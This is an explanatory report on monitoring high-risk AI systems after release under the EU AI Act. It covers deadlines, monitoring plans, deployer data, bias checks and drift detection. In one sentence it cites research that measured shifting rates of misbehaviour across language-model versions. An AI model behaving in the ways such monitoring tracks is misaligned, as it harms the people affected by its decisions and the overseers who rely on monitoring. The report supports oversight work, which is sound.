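# Monitoring high-risk AI after release and detecting slow harm to institutions

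## What post-market monitoring is and when the EU duties apply

In post-market monitoring, the maker of a product systematically collects and reviews experience with it after people have begun to use it. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is making this a legal duty for the makers of certain AI systems. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The monitoring's stated purpose is to show quickly whether a system needs correction.

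Such a duty is needed because developers test a system before sale on data that already exist, usually in conditions they have chosen. Suppose a system scores housing benefit claims by likelihood of fraud. Its developer can measure how well the score separates known fraud from honest claims in past files. Those tests won't show what happens when a factory closes and thousands of people with no claims history apply in the same month, or when parliament changes the income rules. Caseworkers who treated a high score as a hint in the first weeks may treat it as proof a year later. The agency may also connect the score to another program that fills in applicants' income automatically, so that errors in one program affect the other. And if investigators open only the files with high scores, the agency will learn very little about fraud among the rest.

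### Provider, deployer, authority

Suppose a software company builds this fraud score and sells it under its own name to a national benefits agency. The company is the *provider*. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The agency is the *deployer*, the body that uses the system under its own authority. An agency whose own data team writes the score and runs it in-house is both provider and deployer.

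The *market surveillance authority* is the national body that supervises AI systems on the market and receives reports of serious incidents, a legal category of grave harms. For some systems, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, takes on this role. Since July 2026 it has had sole authority, with some exceptions, over systems built on a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks, such as a large language model) when the same company or group developed both the system and the model. If the fraud score ran on the vendor's own language model, the vendor would answer to the AI Office, while the benefits agency would answer to its national authority.

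A *high-risk AI system* belongs to the most strictly regulated category that the Act permits. A system can qualify because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and the examination of asylum applications. It can also qualify as a product regulated under the laws in Annex I, such as a medical device or a lift, or as a safety component of one, if the product requires third-party assessment.

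The fraud score is probably high-risk, although Annex III does not name fraud scoring in benefits. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. A score that leads the agency to stop or recover payments fits those words closely. A score that only ranks files for a human investigator is more arguable, because Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk. But that exemption does not apply to systems that profile individuals, which a score for each claimant normally does. The explicit exception for detecting financial fraud is in the neighbouring point on credit scoring and does not cover benefits agencies. The Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), an overview by the Future of Privacy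 Forum, a think tank.

### Where the duty comes from

Post-market monitoring began with medicines. Around 1960, thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Governments responded by setting up systems for reporting suspected side effects after approval, since clinical trials are too small and too short to reveal rare or late effects. EU law later required medical device manufacturers to run their own surveillance systems, and general product safety law requires producers to follow up on dangers and, if necessary, recall goods.

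The AI Act borrows from existing product law. Its market surveillance authorities work under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product supervision. For AI systems that are also medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* limits the provider's reporting duty to breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Providers report deaths and injuries under medical device law.

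Post-market monitoring carries over assumptions from product law, which works best when there is one product, one maker and an event that somebody notices. A pill has the same composition in every pharmacy, but the accuracy of a fraud score depends on who applies for benefits that year and how caseworkers use the score.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

Under the original Act, most high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved both dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). In recital 40 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the legislators explained that they moved the dates because technical standards, guidance and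 national authorities were late. The complaint about national authorities was fair, since FPF found in late July 2026 that only a few member states, including Ireland, Italy and Latvia, had notified the Commission of their single point of contact.

The dates that matter for monitoring, most of which also appear in FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), are these:

| Date | What begins or falls due |
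|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | General application of the AI Act, except for provisions with their own dates |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission's deadline for guidance and a voluntary template on the post-market monitoring plan |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3) for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
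| 31 December 2030 | Compliance deadline for older AI components of the EU's large-scale IT systems, listed in Annex X |

The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, and almost none of the AI Act applies directly to products in Section B. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements, including monitoring and incident reporting, to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For products that remain in Section A, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, the Commission may limit AI Act duties that duplicate sectoral ones. That power covers only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so the Commission cannot use it to limit the monitoring and reporting duties.

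### Do the monitoring duties already apply?

Article 72 of the Act contains the duty to monitor, and Article 73 the duty to report serious incidents. Both are in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The enacted amendment to Article 113, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, sets new dates for those three sections but not for Articles 72 and 73, so both apply from the general date of 2 August 2026. However, they bind providers of *high-risk* systems, and Article 6, which defines those systems, is in the postponed part. Read literally, the law has since August 2026 required providers to monitor a class of systems whose definition does not yet apply.

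Published sources disagree about when the duties start. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, has Articles 72 and 73 applying from 2 August 2026 to products under Section A of Annex I, and treats this as the Omnibus bringing the duties forward. That reading probably stems from a deletion in Article 113. The old version delayed Article 6(1), the rule for products, together with "the corresponding obligations in this Regulation", until August 2027. The new version omits the quoted phrase, which was the only wording that expressly delayed the monitoring duty for products. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, instead has the reporting duty starting on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for products.

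Other sources do not settle when the duties apply. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, but it predates the Omnibus. White & Case stress that the deferral does not extend beyond Chapter III, though their main example of a duty that is not deferred is transparency. Table.Briefings' *Co-Rapporteurs Package proposal* (2026), a draft from March 2026, includes the missing phrase, "and corresponding obligations", in Article 111(2), the exemption for older systems. The enacted paragraph omits the phrase, but that is too little evidence to show what the negotiators intended.

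The later dates are the better reading, for reasons that have to be inferred from the wording:

- The monitoring plan forms part of the technical documentation, and the duty to draw up that documentation is itself in the postponed part of the Act.
- The Commission's guidance on the plan is not due until September 2027, an odd date for a duty already in force.
- For machinery, the legislators tied the equivalents of Articles 72 and 73 to 2 August 2028, and explained in recital 42 that they wanted to align with the start of the high-risk rules.
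- Article 111(2) exempts systems that reach the market before Chapter III applies. It covers "this Regulation" as a whole, so it seems to reach Articles 72 and 73 as well, and that would leave no provider for those articles to bind in the meantime.

The exemption is the strongest of these points because it would hold even if Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since August 2026. But the legislators did not state this result in their recitals on the timetable, and a market surveillance authority could disagree. A medical device maker must already run a surveillance system under device law, so it loses little by including the AI component now.

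### Systems already on the market

Under the same exemption, a high-risk system first sold or put into service before the relevant date (2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I) stays outside the Act's high-risk regime until its design changes significantly, even long after the transition ends. The prohibitions in Article 5 apply regardless. According to recital 39, the exemption applies to a type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the date may keep selling units of that type and model afterwards, with no new obligations, as long as the design stays the same.

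A significant change of design ends the exemption, and the provider must then comply in full, including with the conformity assessment. The Act does not define "significant change" separately, but Recital 177 of the original Act equates it in substance with "substantial modification". Article 3 defines that as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. This definition is awkward to apply to older systems, which never had such an assessment. The terms "units" and "models" also suit physical products such as lifts and infusion pumps better than a hosted service that its provider retrains every quarter, and it is unclear whether routine retraining counts as a change of design.

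The exemption may also discourage providers from repairing old systems. If a system has become less accurate and fixing it requires a redesign, the provider loses the exemption by making the fix. No study has yet measured whether providers leave such systems alone for this reason, and none could before the dates arrive, but the incentive follows from the text of the law.

Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. The Omnibus kept this date from the original Act. If the benefits agency buys its fraud score in March 2027 and the design stays the same, the vendor and the agency have until August 2030. If the vendor redesigns the score in March 2028, the full rules apply from then. A different score that first comes on the market in January 2028 must comply from the start. A private bank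 using a credit score first sold in 2027 has no final deadline, so Article 72 may never apply to that score if nobody redesigns it.

### One system, one model, or society

Monitoring under Article 72 covers a single system. The provider of the fraud score collects evidence on whether the score still works and which claimants it works badly for.

A powerful general-purpose model needs a different kind of monitoring because thousands of systems can be built on it. The same model might draft the agency's letters, summarise files for the tribunal that hears appeals, and help a claimant write the complaint. A fault in the model would affect all three uses, but the developer might see none of the resulting decisions. The Act places separate duties on the developers of the most capable models.

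Society, or one of its institutions, is even harder to monitor. Suppose the fraud score, the tribunal's summarising tool and a local newspaper's automated reporting all pass their checks for ten years. In that time, appeals could still fall because claimants have given up on them, experienced caseworkers could retire and leave nobody who can judge a claim unaided, and reporters could stop attending hearings. Article 1 of the Act includes democracy and the rule of law among the things to protect, but a provider would find no sign of this decline in its own system's logs, and Article 72 does not require it to look further.

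The AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. In finance and much academic writing, the term means risk that arises from how many parts interact, so that the whole can fail even though each part looked sound. If a benefits agency slowly lost its competence while using a dozen modest, well-tested tools, an economist would call that systemic risk, but the Act's definition would not cover it.

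## Writing a monitoring plan and getting the data

Article 72 leaves the provider to decide most of what a monitoring plan contains. The four paragraphs of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the Commission's online edition of the amended text, do not specify any quantity to measure. The provider must run a monitoring system based on a written plan and include the plan in the technical documentation. That documentation must be ready before the system is sold, so the maker of the benefit fraud score must decide what to measure, and who will supply the numbers, before any caseworker has used the score.

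### What Article 72 requires

The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and to the system's risks. The provider's size matters only under Article 17, which covers its quality management system (the written procedures, including monitoring, by which it keeps its products compliant). Article 17 has always let providers scale those procedures to their size, provided they keep the rigour that compliance demands. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council added only that this applies in particular to small and medium-sized companies and to small mid-caps, the next size up. A five-person firm whose system scores every housing benefit claimant in a country could write shorter reports than a large vendor, but it would struggle to argue that it need not count wrongful flags.

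The provider must also "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data, so a support mailbox would not be enough. The data may come from deployers or other sources. If the benefits agency sends nothing, the provider can still study published tribunal statistics or run its own test files through the scoring system.

This work continues throughout the system's lifetime. The Act does not define "lifetime", but the natural reading is that it ends when the last deployer stops using the system. A vendor that launches a third version in 2030 would still have to monitor the second if one regional office still used it.

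The plan also has to record which version each customer is running. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital triage system that the provider retrains overnight for about a month during an outbreak, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes that the provider can't see. The provider has sold the same product to twelve institutions. Monitoring results from the first hospital would reveal little about the other eleven unless the plan recorded versions and local changes.

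The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still complies with Chapter III, Section 2. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, turned the core requirements of that section, Articles 9 to 15, into guiding questions for hiring tools. For the fraud score, a monitoring plan could ask:

- Article 9, risk management: have risks appeared that the risk file does not list?
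- Article 10, data governance: do the training data still resemble the people now claiming?
- Article 11, technical documentation: does it describe the version in use?
- Article 12, record-keeping: could someone reconstruct from the logs how the system produced a given score?
- Article 13, information for deployers: do caseworkers know what a high score means and where it is unreliable?
- Article 14, human oversight: do caseworkers still disagree with the score when the file gives them reason to?
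- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: does the score still separate fraud from honest claims, and does it withstand faulty inputs and attacks?

A plan that tracked accuracy alone would cover a third of the last item.

The provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems "where relevant", but Article 72 gives no test of relevance. A sensible test is whether another system's output feeds into this one, or whether both influence the same decision. The program that fills in applicants' income would qualify. Getting the data is difficult because the fraud score's vendor has no right under Article 72 to demand it from the income program's vendor, and perhaps only the agency can see both systems.

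The duty to collect data does not cover the sensitive operational data of deployers that are law-enforcement authorities. Under the Act, data falls into this category only if it relates to preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime and its disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. A benefits agency that only recovers overpayments could not normally use this exemption. An agency whose investigators have criminal powers under national law might be able to withhold live case files, but disclosing a monthly count of closed cases would rarely endanger a prosecution.

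Providers that already monitor under other EU laws may add the AI elements to their existing plan, if the result protects people equally well. This applies to makers of products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, and to financial institutions whose credit or insurance systems fall under point 5 of Annex III. The fraud score is also a point 5 system, but neither its vendor nor the agency is a financial institution, so the score needs its own plan.

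### From a binding template to a voluntary one

The original Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the Commission to adopt a binding template for every provider, with a list of required elements, by 2 February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. In recital 41, the legislators explained that the EU should impose uniform conditions only where strictly necessary, and that the change would let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. They kept the guidance because providers still needed clarity about how to comply.

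The word "voluntary" appears in the recital, but Article 72(3) refers only to "a template". Article 72(4), which the Omnibus did not change, still has providers merge their plans "using the template". Taken literally, this means a medical device maker that combines its two plans would have to use a form that is optional for everyone else. This is probably a drafting oversight, and the guidance could correct it.

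There is a good case for flexibility in monitoring plans. An infusion pump can injure a patient within minutes and reports its own faults, whereas a fraud score does harm through letters, stopped payments and appeals that last a year. A form that suited both would consist mostly of general headings, which a provider could fill in without learning anything. Companies with working surveillance systems would also spend money copying the same information into the new form.

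Uniform monitoring plans would make it easier to compare systems. Suppose four vendors sell fraud scores to agencies in different countries. One vendor reports the share of honest claimants that its score flags, another reports the share of flagged claimants who turn out to be honest, and the other two report "accuracy". An authority could not tell from these figures which score was worst, or whether all four had deteriorated in the same recession. Ferrario, writing about compliance reporting in general, recommends standardised, auditable reports that can be compared over time and between deployments.

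The stronger position is a compromise in which the template has a short common core and leaves the rest to providers. The core could define a few error rates, set the reporting period and specify how providers identify versions. Nothing in the Omnibus prevents the Commission from writing its template that way. Whether providers adopt it will depend on their customers and supervisors. A public agency, for example, could require the template in its next tender.

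### European standards so far

Technical standards will supply some of the missing detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews whether each harmonised standard reflects the law. Once it has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers.

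The first such standard is EN 18286, on quality management. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement by CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies that wrote the standard, presents it as a way to show conformity with Article 17. The bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Official Journal reference followed on 14 October, as Digital Policy Alert records. The October 2025 draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, was written for every sector and covered post-market monitoring in a clause of about two pages. A standard that general can require a provider to have a monitoring procedure, but it cannot specify which errors a fraud-score vendor should count, so a well-run procedure may still track the wrong thing.

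Other standards are further behind. CEN's draft on logging, the *AI trustworthiness framework*, has been out for comment since 28 May 2026 and is projected to be published on 30 May 2027. Its cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, has a projected date of 12 January 2027. EN 18286 took about three months to get from adoption to the Official Journal. At that pace, the logging standard would take effect around September 2027, about three months before providers of Annex III systems must comply, though projected dates for AI standards have slipped before.

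To save time, the standards bodies allowed AI drafts that pass the comment stage to skip the final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary, and defers comments on these drafts to the next edition. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission on how openly these organisations work. Her request matters for monitoring because a logging standard determines which events providers record, and outsiders cannot later study unrecorded events.

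### From a risk to a response

A provider can start the plan from its risk file, the list of possible harms it must already keep under Article 9. For each risk, it chooses an indicator, a data source, a baseline and an alarm threshold, and names a responsible person and a planned response.

Suppose the file lists the risk that the score flags honest people whose circumstances have suddenly changed. A usable indicator is the share of flagged cases in which investigators find no fraud. The agency's case system holds those results. If the baseline from the test before launch was 60%, the provider might set the alarm to go off when the share reaches 70% for two months in a row. The provider then names its monitoring lead and a counterpart at the agency. When the alarm goes off, the agency stops sending newly unemployed claimants to investigators based on the score, and the provider tests the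 score again on recent cases.

The right baseline depends on the question. Comparing the score's current performance with the provider's own test result shows whether it has got worse since launch. To learn whether the score is better than what it replaced, the agency needs its caseworkers' error rate from the year before launch, and it has to save that figure before the old process disappears.

The table applies the same steps to six risks. All the figures are invented. A real provider would set its alarms using statistical methods that account for chance variation.

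| Risk | Indicator | Data source | Baseline | Alarm | Who acts, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score flags honest claimants | Share of flagged files with no fraud | Agency's investigation results, monthly | 60% in the test before launch | 70% for two months | Provider's monitoring lead retests; agency suspends referrals for the affected claims |
| Score misses fraud | Fraud rate in a random sample of cleared files | 500 random checks a quarter | 2% in the first sample | 4% | Agency's audit head widens the sample; provider reviews the model |
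| Errors fall more heavily on one group | Gap between groups in the share of honest claimants flagged | Agency's own calculation, passed on as totals | 1 percentage point in testing | 3 points | Provider's fairness lead looks for the cause; agency reviews recent flags in that group |
| Caseworkers treat the score as proof | Share of stopped payments with no evidence on file except the score | Agency auditors read 100 files a quarter | 3% in the first quarter | 10% | Head of casework requires written reasons and retrains staff |
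| Income program feeds errors into the score | Share of flags that vanish when staff enter verified income | 200 flagged files scored twice each month | 2% in a joint test before connection | 6% | Agency returns to manual entry; both vendors trace the fault |
| Claimants differ from those in the training data | Share of applicants with no claims history | Automatic logs, weekly | Same month in the past three years | Twice the baseline | Provider's data scientist checks accuracy for the new applicants and warns the agency |

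The fifth row shows why a plan should cover interactions between systems separately. The fraud score might work as designed, and the income program might be right in 98% of cases. But a wrong income figure looks like a false declaration, so the program's rare errors would be concentrated among the files the score flags. Each vendor's accuracy figure could still look normal. The double scoring finds the problem because it changes only the input.

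A named person also needs the power to act. For *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models independently code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and he found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 he kept. Where someone could have stopped a system that caused informational, economic or societal harm, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional, such as the authority to order a halt. For physical harm it was mostly technical. The 80% share may not hold for AI systems in general, because the data cover only recorded incidents. The distinction between legal or institutional obstacles and technical ones still applies to the fraud score, which the agency could switch off in a minute. If the monitoring lead works for the vendor and only the agency's director can suspend the score, the plan should state how the lead reaches the director and how soon the director must decide.

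### How data reach the provider

The automatic log is the most regular source of data. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events in a way that supports monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. For each claim, the fraud-scoring system might log the time, the version, the input values and the score. CEN's logging draft also counts an expected change that fails to happen as an event. For example, if the nightly income data does not arrive, the log should show it, because the score may be based on last month's figures.

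Provider and deployer must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. For irreversible harm, the CEN draft would require logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A family that loses its home after the agency wrongly stops its housing benefit may win its appeal fourteen months later. If the agency kept logs for only six months, it would already have deleted the record of the score. Data protection law favors shorter retention, so the plan should justify the period it sets.

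The agency holds much of the remaining evidence. Article 26, which the Omnibus left unchanged, requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use and, where relevant, to inform the provider. If the agency has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must notify the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay and suspend use. Separate rules require faster reporting of serious incidents. Deployers must also assign oversight to competent people and, where they control the input data, make sure those data are relevant and sufficiently representative.

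Deployers monitor according to the provider's instructions, so the provider partly decides what they watch. An instruction to "monitor performance" would be too vague for a caseworker to act on, whereas a monthly count of flagged files that investigators closed without finding fraud would produce the first row of the table. But Article 26 does not generally require deployers to send the provider a regular data file, and Article 72 mentions only that they "may" provide data, so the contract has to fill this gap. It should cover investigation results, the random checks, and notice whenever the agency changes its workflow or connects another program.

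The provider may also depend on a supplier. Punzi and colleagues found that a company building a hiring tool on someone else's general-purpose model may lack the technical information it needs to demonstrate compliance before and after release. The amended Article 25(4) requires the provider and such suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. For monitoring, the most useful clause would require advance notice of changes to the model, so that the vendor could run its tests on the new version before it affected the agency's claimants.

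Complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure, but they are an incomplete record. Claimants write to the agency and rarely to the vendor. Some will not know that a score played a part, although deployers must tell people when they use an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about them. The logging draft counts interference with a fundamental right as harm even if the person is unaware of it, and such cases will never appear in a complaints file. A fall in complaints is also hard to interpret, because the score may have improved or claimants may have decided that complaining is pointless.

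Audits are slower and more expensive than the other sources, but they can explain why the events those sources record happened. A log might record that a caseworker had a file open for forty seconds before stopping a payment. An auditor who reads the file and talks to the caseworker can find out whether the evidence was obvious or the caseworker simply trusted the score.

### Late outcomes and cleared files

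Even a cooperative agency cannot send final results until investigations and appeals are over. Suppose the score flags 200 files in January. By the end of March, investigators have closed 50 and found fraud in 35, so the score appears to be right 70% of the time. But those files closed early because an employer's records settled them at once. When investigators finish the last file in December, they have found fraud in 80 of the 200, or 40%. The next year a tribunal overturns ten of those findings, and the figure drops to 35%.

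A provider can avoid part of this error by comparing groups of files at the same age. It would compare January's flags after six months with February's flags after six months, and leave out files less than six months old. The resulting figure would always describe the system as it was half a year ago. Faster indicators, such as the share of applicants with no claims history, can give earlier signs of trouble, but they do not measure how many decisions were wrong.

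The agency may never learn whether the claims that the score cleared were fraudulent, because investigators open only the flagged files. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Suppose 100,000 people file claims, the score flags 2,000 of them and investigators find 800 frauds. The agency's records would be the same whether 0.1% or 1% of the 98,000 cleared claims were fraudulent. At 0.1%, the score missed 98 frauds and caught 89% of the total. At 1%, it missed 980 and caught 45%.

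Random checks are one remedy. If investigators examine 1,000 cleared files chosen at random and find ten frauds, the best estimate is that 1% of cleared files are fraudulent. With so few frauds in the sample, the plausible range (a 95% confidence interval) runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the score catches between roughly 31% and 63% of all fraud. This range is wide, but without the sample the agency could not have ruled out a catch rate of 89%.

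These checks take investigators away from suspicious files and subject people nobody suspects to scrutiny. The agency can reduce the burden by starting with records it already holds and contacting the claimant only if it finds a discrepancy. It can also sample more heavily just below the cut-off, where missed fraud is more likely, and correct for this with weights when it calculates the overall rate. Investigators should not know which files come from the random sample, because they may look less closely at a file that scored below the cut-off.

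The same gap can distort the next version of the score if the vendor retrains only on investigated files, because the old score selected those files. Suppose the old score flagged single parents too often. The training data would then contain many frauds by single parents and few by anyone else, because investigators seldom checked other people. Randomly checked files give the vendor some examples that the old score did not select.

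### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Checking whether errors fall more heavily on one group requires knowing who belongs to it. The agency can often use its ordinary records of sex, age and nationality for this under general data protection law. EU law normally forbids organisations to process "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only where strictly necessary. It already applies, ahead of the high-risk rules, so that providers can prepare.

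The exception has strict conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use technically and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality duties, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
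- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have sufficed.

Earlier law gave this permission to providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus extended it to their deployers, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, where a bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. One example, in recital 9, is a risk-scoring tool for permits and licences that keeps certain groups from public services.

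The agency seems to have a clearer legal basis for live monitoring than the vendor, because its permission as a deployer isn't linked to particular data sets. The vendor's permission as a provider refers to the bias checks in Article 10, which concern training, validation and testing data. A vendor could argue that live results become testing data when it uses them to re-examine the score, but no court has ruled on this.

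The ban on sharing also prevents the agency from sending the vendor a list of claimants with their ethnicity, so the agency has to work out the error rates itself. It can then send the vendor the totals, after merging groups so small that a reader could recognise individuals. The agency can still see trends under the deletion rule if it keeps the rates each time it deletes the personal records.

The agency has no obligation to do any of this, and Article 4a(2) states expressly that it creates no duty to look for bias. If the agency declines, the vendor can use rough substitutes, such as the average income or migrant share of a claimant's district, and should record in the plan how little these reveal about individuals.

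### Plans that exist only on paper

A provider may find it cheaper to write a good plan than to carry one out. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model this choice mathematically. A vendor first decides how easy its system will be to audit, *t*, and how much to do to reduce harm, *e*. The deployer then decides how closely to monitor, *m*. The probability that usable evidence comes to light is

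p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm),

where α and β measure how much auditability and monitoring each contribute. Buyers demand a minimum level of auditability. The vendor meets it and goes no further, because more openness costs money and raises the chance of a penalty. It reduces harm only as far as the expected penalty makes worthwhile.

Evidence is less useful to a deployer that cannot leave its vendor. In the model, a switching cost *s* divides the deployer's chance of redress by 1 + *s*, so a locked-in deployer monitors less and the vendor then does less to prevent harm. In the worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing. Without independent audits, it falls to 0.37 with a switching cost of 9 and to 0.27 with a switching cost of 1. Adding strong independent audits brings it to zero. Burnat and Davidson chose these values for illustration, and the zero depends on how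 strong they assume the audits to be. The same mechanism applies to the fraud score. Once an agency has built its casework around the score, the vendor knows that the agency could need years to replace it.

There are no inspection findings under Article 72 to test the model against yet, because the high-risk rules start in December 2027 at the earliest. But an inspector could look for several problems. The plan might not have been updated since the original conformity assessment, although the vendor has retrained the score six times. Its indicators might repeat the wording of the law, with a promise to monitor accuracy "regularly" but no baseline or threshold. The person named as responsible might have left the company. The complaints register might be empty for a year in which the agency received forty letters about the score.

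A long run of reports without an alarm may mean that the system is sound, that the thresholds are too loose, or that the data has stopped arriving. The inspector can ask for the raw figures behind one monthly report and recalculate the result. If there has been an alarm, the inspector can follow it from the log entry to the email, the decision and the change in the software, and check the dates. The inspector can also ask the agency which data it sent and when, because a vendor can tidy its own files before an inspection but cannot easily alter the agency's records.

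## Detecting that a deployed system has got worse

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, but sets no figure. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that the provider has to make value judgements before it can measure accuracy, such as how much worse it is to miss a case than to raise a false alarm. Those judgements also determine what counts as getting worse. If 1% of benefit claims are fraudulent, a system that cleared every claim would be 99% accurate. A system that started to miss more fraud while flagging fewer honest people could become more accurate overall, and the vendor and the agency might disagree about whether it had got worse. It is safer to track missed fraud and false alarms separately.

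Deployed systems can get worse over time, but some never do. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a guide for hospital departments, cites an experiment in which 91% of 128 combinations of model and data set got worse over time, but warns that this figure is not an estimate of how many products will decline.

### What can change

Results can get worse because the inputs change, because the same inputs come to mean something different, because someone changes the model, or because people start using it differently.

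*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls a change in inputs *covariate shift* if the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. A factory closure can cause it by adding thousands of first-time claimants to the people the fraud score is used on. A software update on a hospital scanner can also cause it. *The impact of updated imaging software*, a study of breast cancer models that read ultrasound images, found that such an update made some models perform worse but not others.

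The outcome can also become more or less common, which is called *label shift*. Suppose a program catches 90% of flu cases and wrongly flags 10% of patients without flu. When 20% of patients have flu, 69% of its flags are correct. When 5% have it, only 32% are correct, although the program has not changed. Similarly, an agency that watched only the share of its fraud flags that were wrong could mistake a fall in fraud for a fault in the score.

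In *concept drift*, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. If parliament allows claimants to keep income they previously had to declare, a pattern that used to suggest fraud no longer does. The claims may look the same as last year's, so checking the inputs would not reveal the problem.

The model can change too, sometimes without the provider's involvement. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's models. The rates of 11 of them rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A provider whose product runs on a hosted model could see shifts of that size after its supplier switches versions.

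The way people use a system often changes as their habits change. Caseworkers may stop reading the case file when a score is high, or another department may use the score for a benefit it was not designed for.

| What changes | Can it be seen without true outcomes? | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Yes | Age, income, scanner type and missing values, compared with a reference period |
| How common the outcome is | Partly | A shift in the mix of scores is a hint, but only outcomes can confirm it |
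| Relation between inputs and outcomes | No | True outcomes for a sample of recent cases |
| The model | The change, yes; whether it is for the worse, no | The same saved cases, run again on every version |
| Use | Mostly | Logs of who uses the system, for which cases, and how often they overrule it |

Rerunning the saved cases takes little effort and helps detect decline. Because the inputs stay the same, any difference in the output must come from the model or from randomness in how it generates answers. A few repeat runs show how large that randomness is.

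Checking whether inputs have changed is therefore an unreliable way to tell whether a system still works. Okunola's *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes the same dilemma in hospitals, where indirect monitoring can miss changes that matter to patients, but direct monitoring needs outcome data that the hospital may not have. American and European regulators encourage monitoring but do not specify a method.

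Dolin and colleagues propose testing separately for a change in the data and for a drop in performance. For the performance test, the provider decides how large a drop, τ, it can tolerate, then tests whether M₀ − M₁ > τ, where M₀ is performance before release and M₁ is performance now. A test for any difference would be less useful, because with 100,000 claims a month it would detect changes too small to matter. According to a review they cite, only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after release.

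### Control charts and cumulative sums

Suppose a group of hospitals uses a program that marks scans showing blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists also read every scan, so the hospitals soon learn which patients had a clot. About 200 patients a month have one, and the program has always missed about 10% of them. The hospitals should expect about 20 misses a month, but chance alone will produce 16 in some months and 25 in others.

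A *control chart* separates such ordinary variation from a real change. Factories have long used control charts, and *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to apply them to medical AI. Limits are commonly set three standard deviations either side of the average. The standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread, is √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) here, or about 4.2 misses, so the limits around the average of 20 are roughly 7 and 33. A month with 33 misses warrants an investigation.

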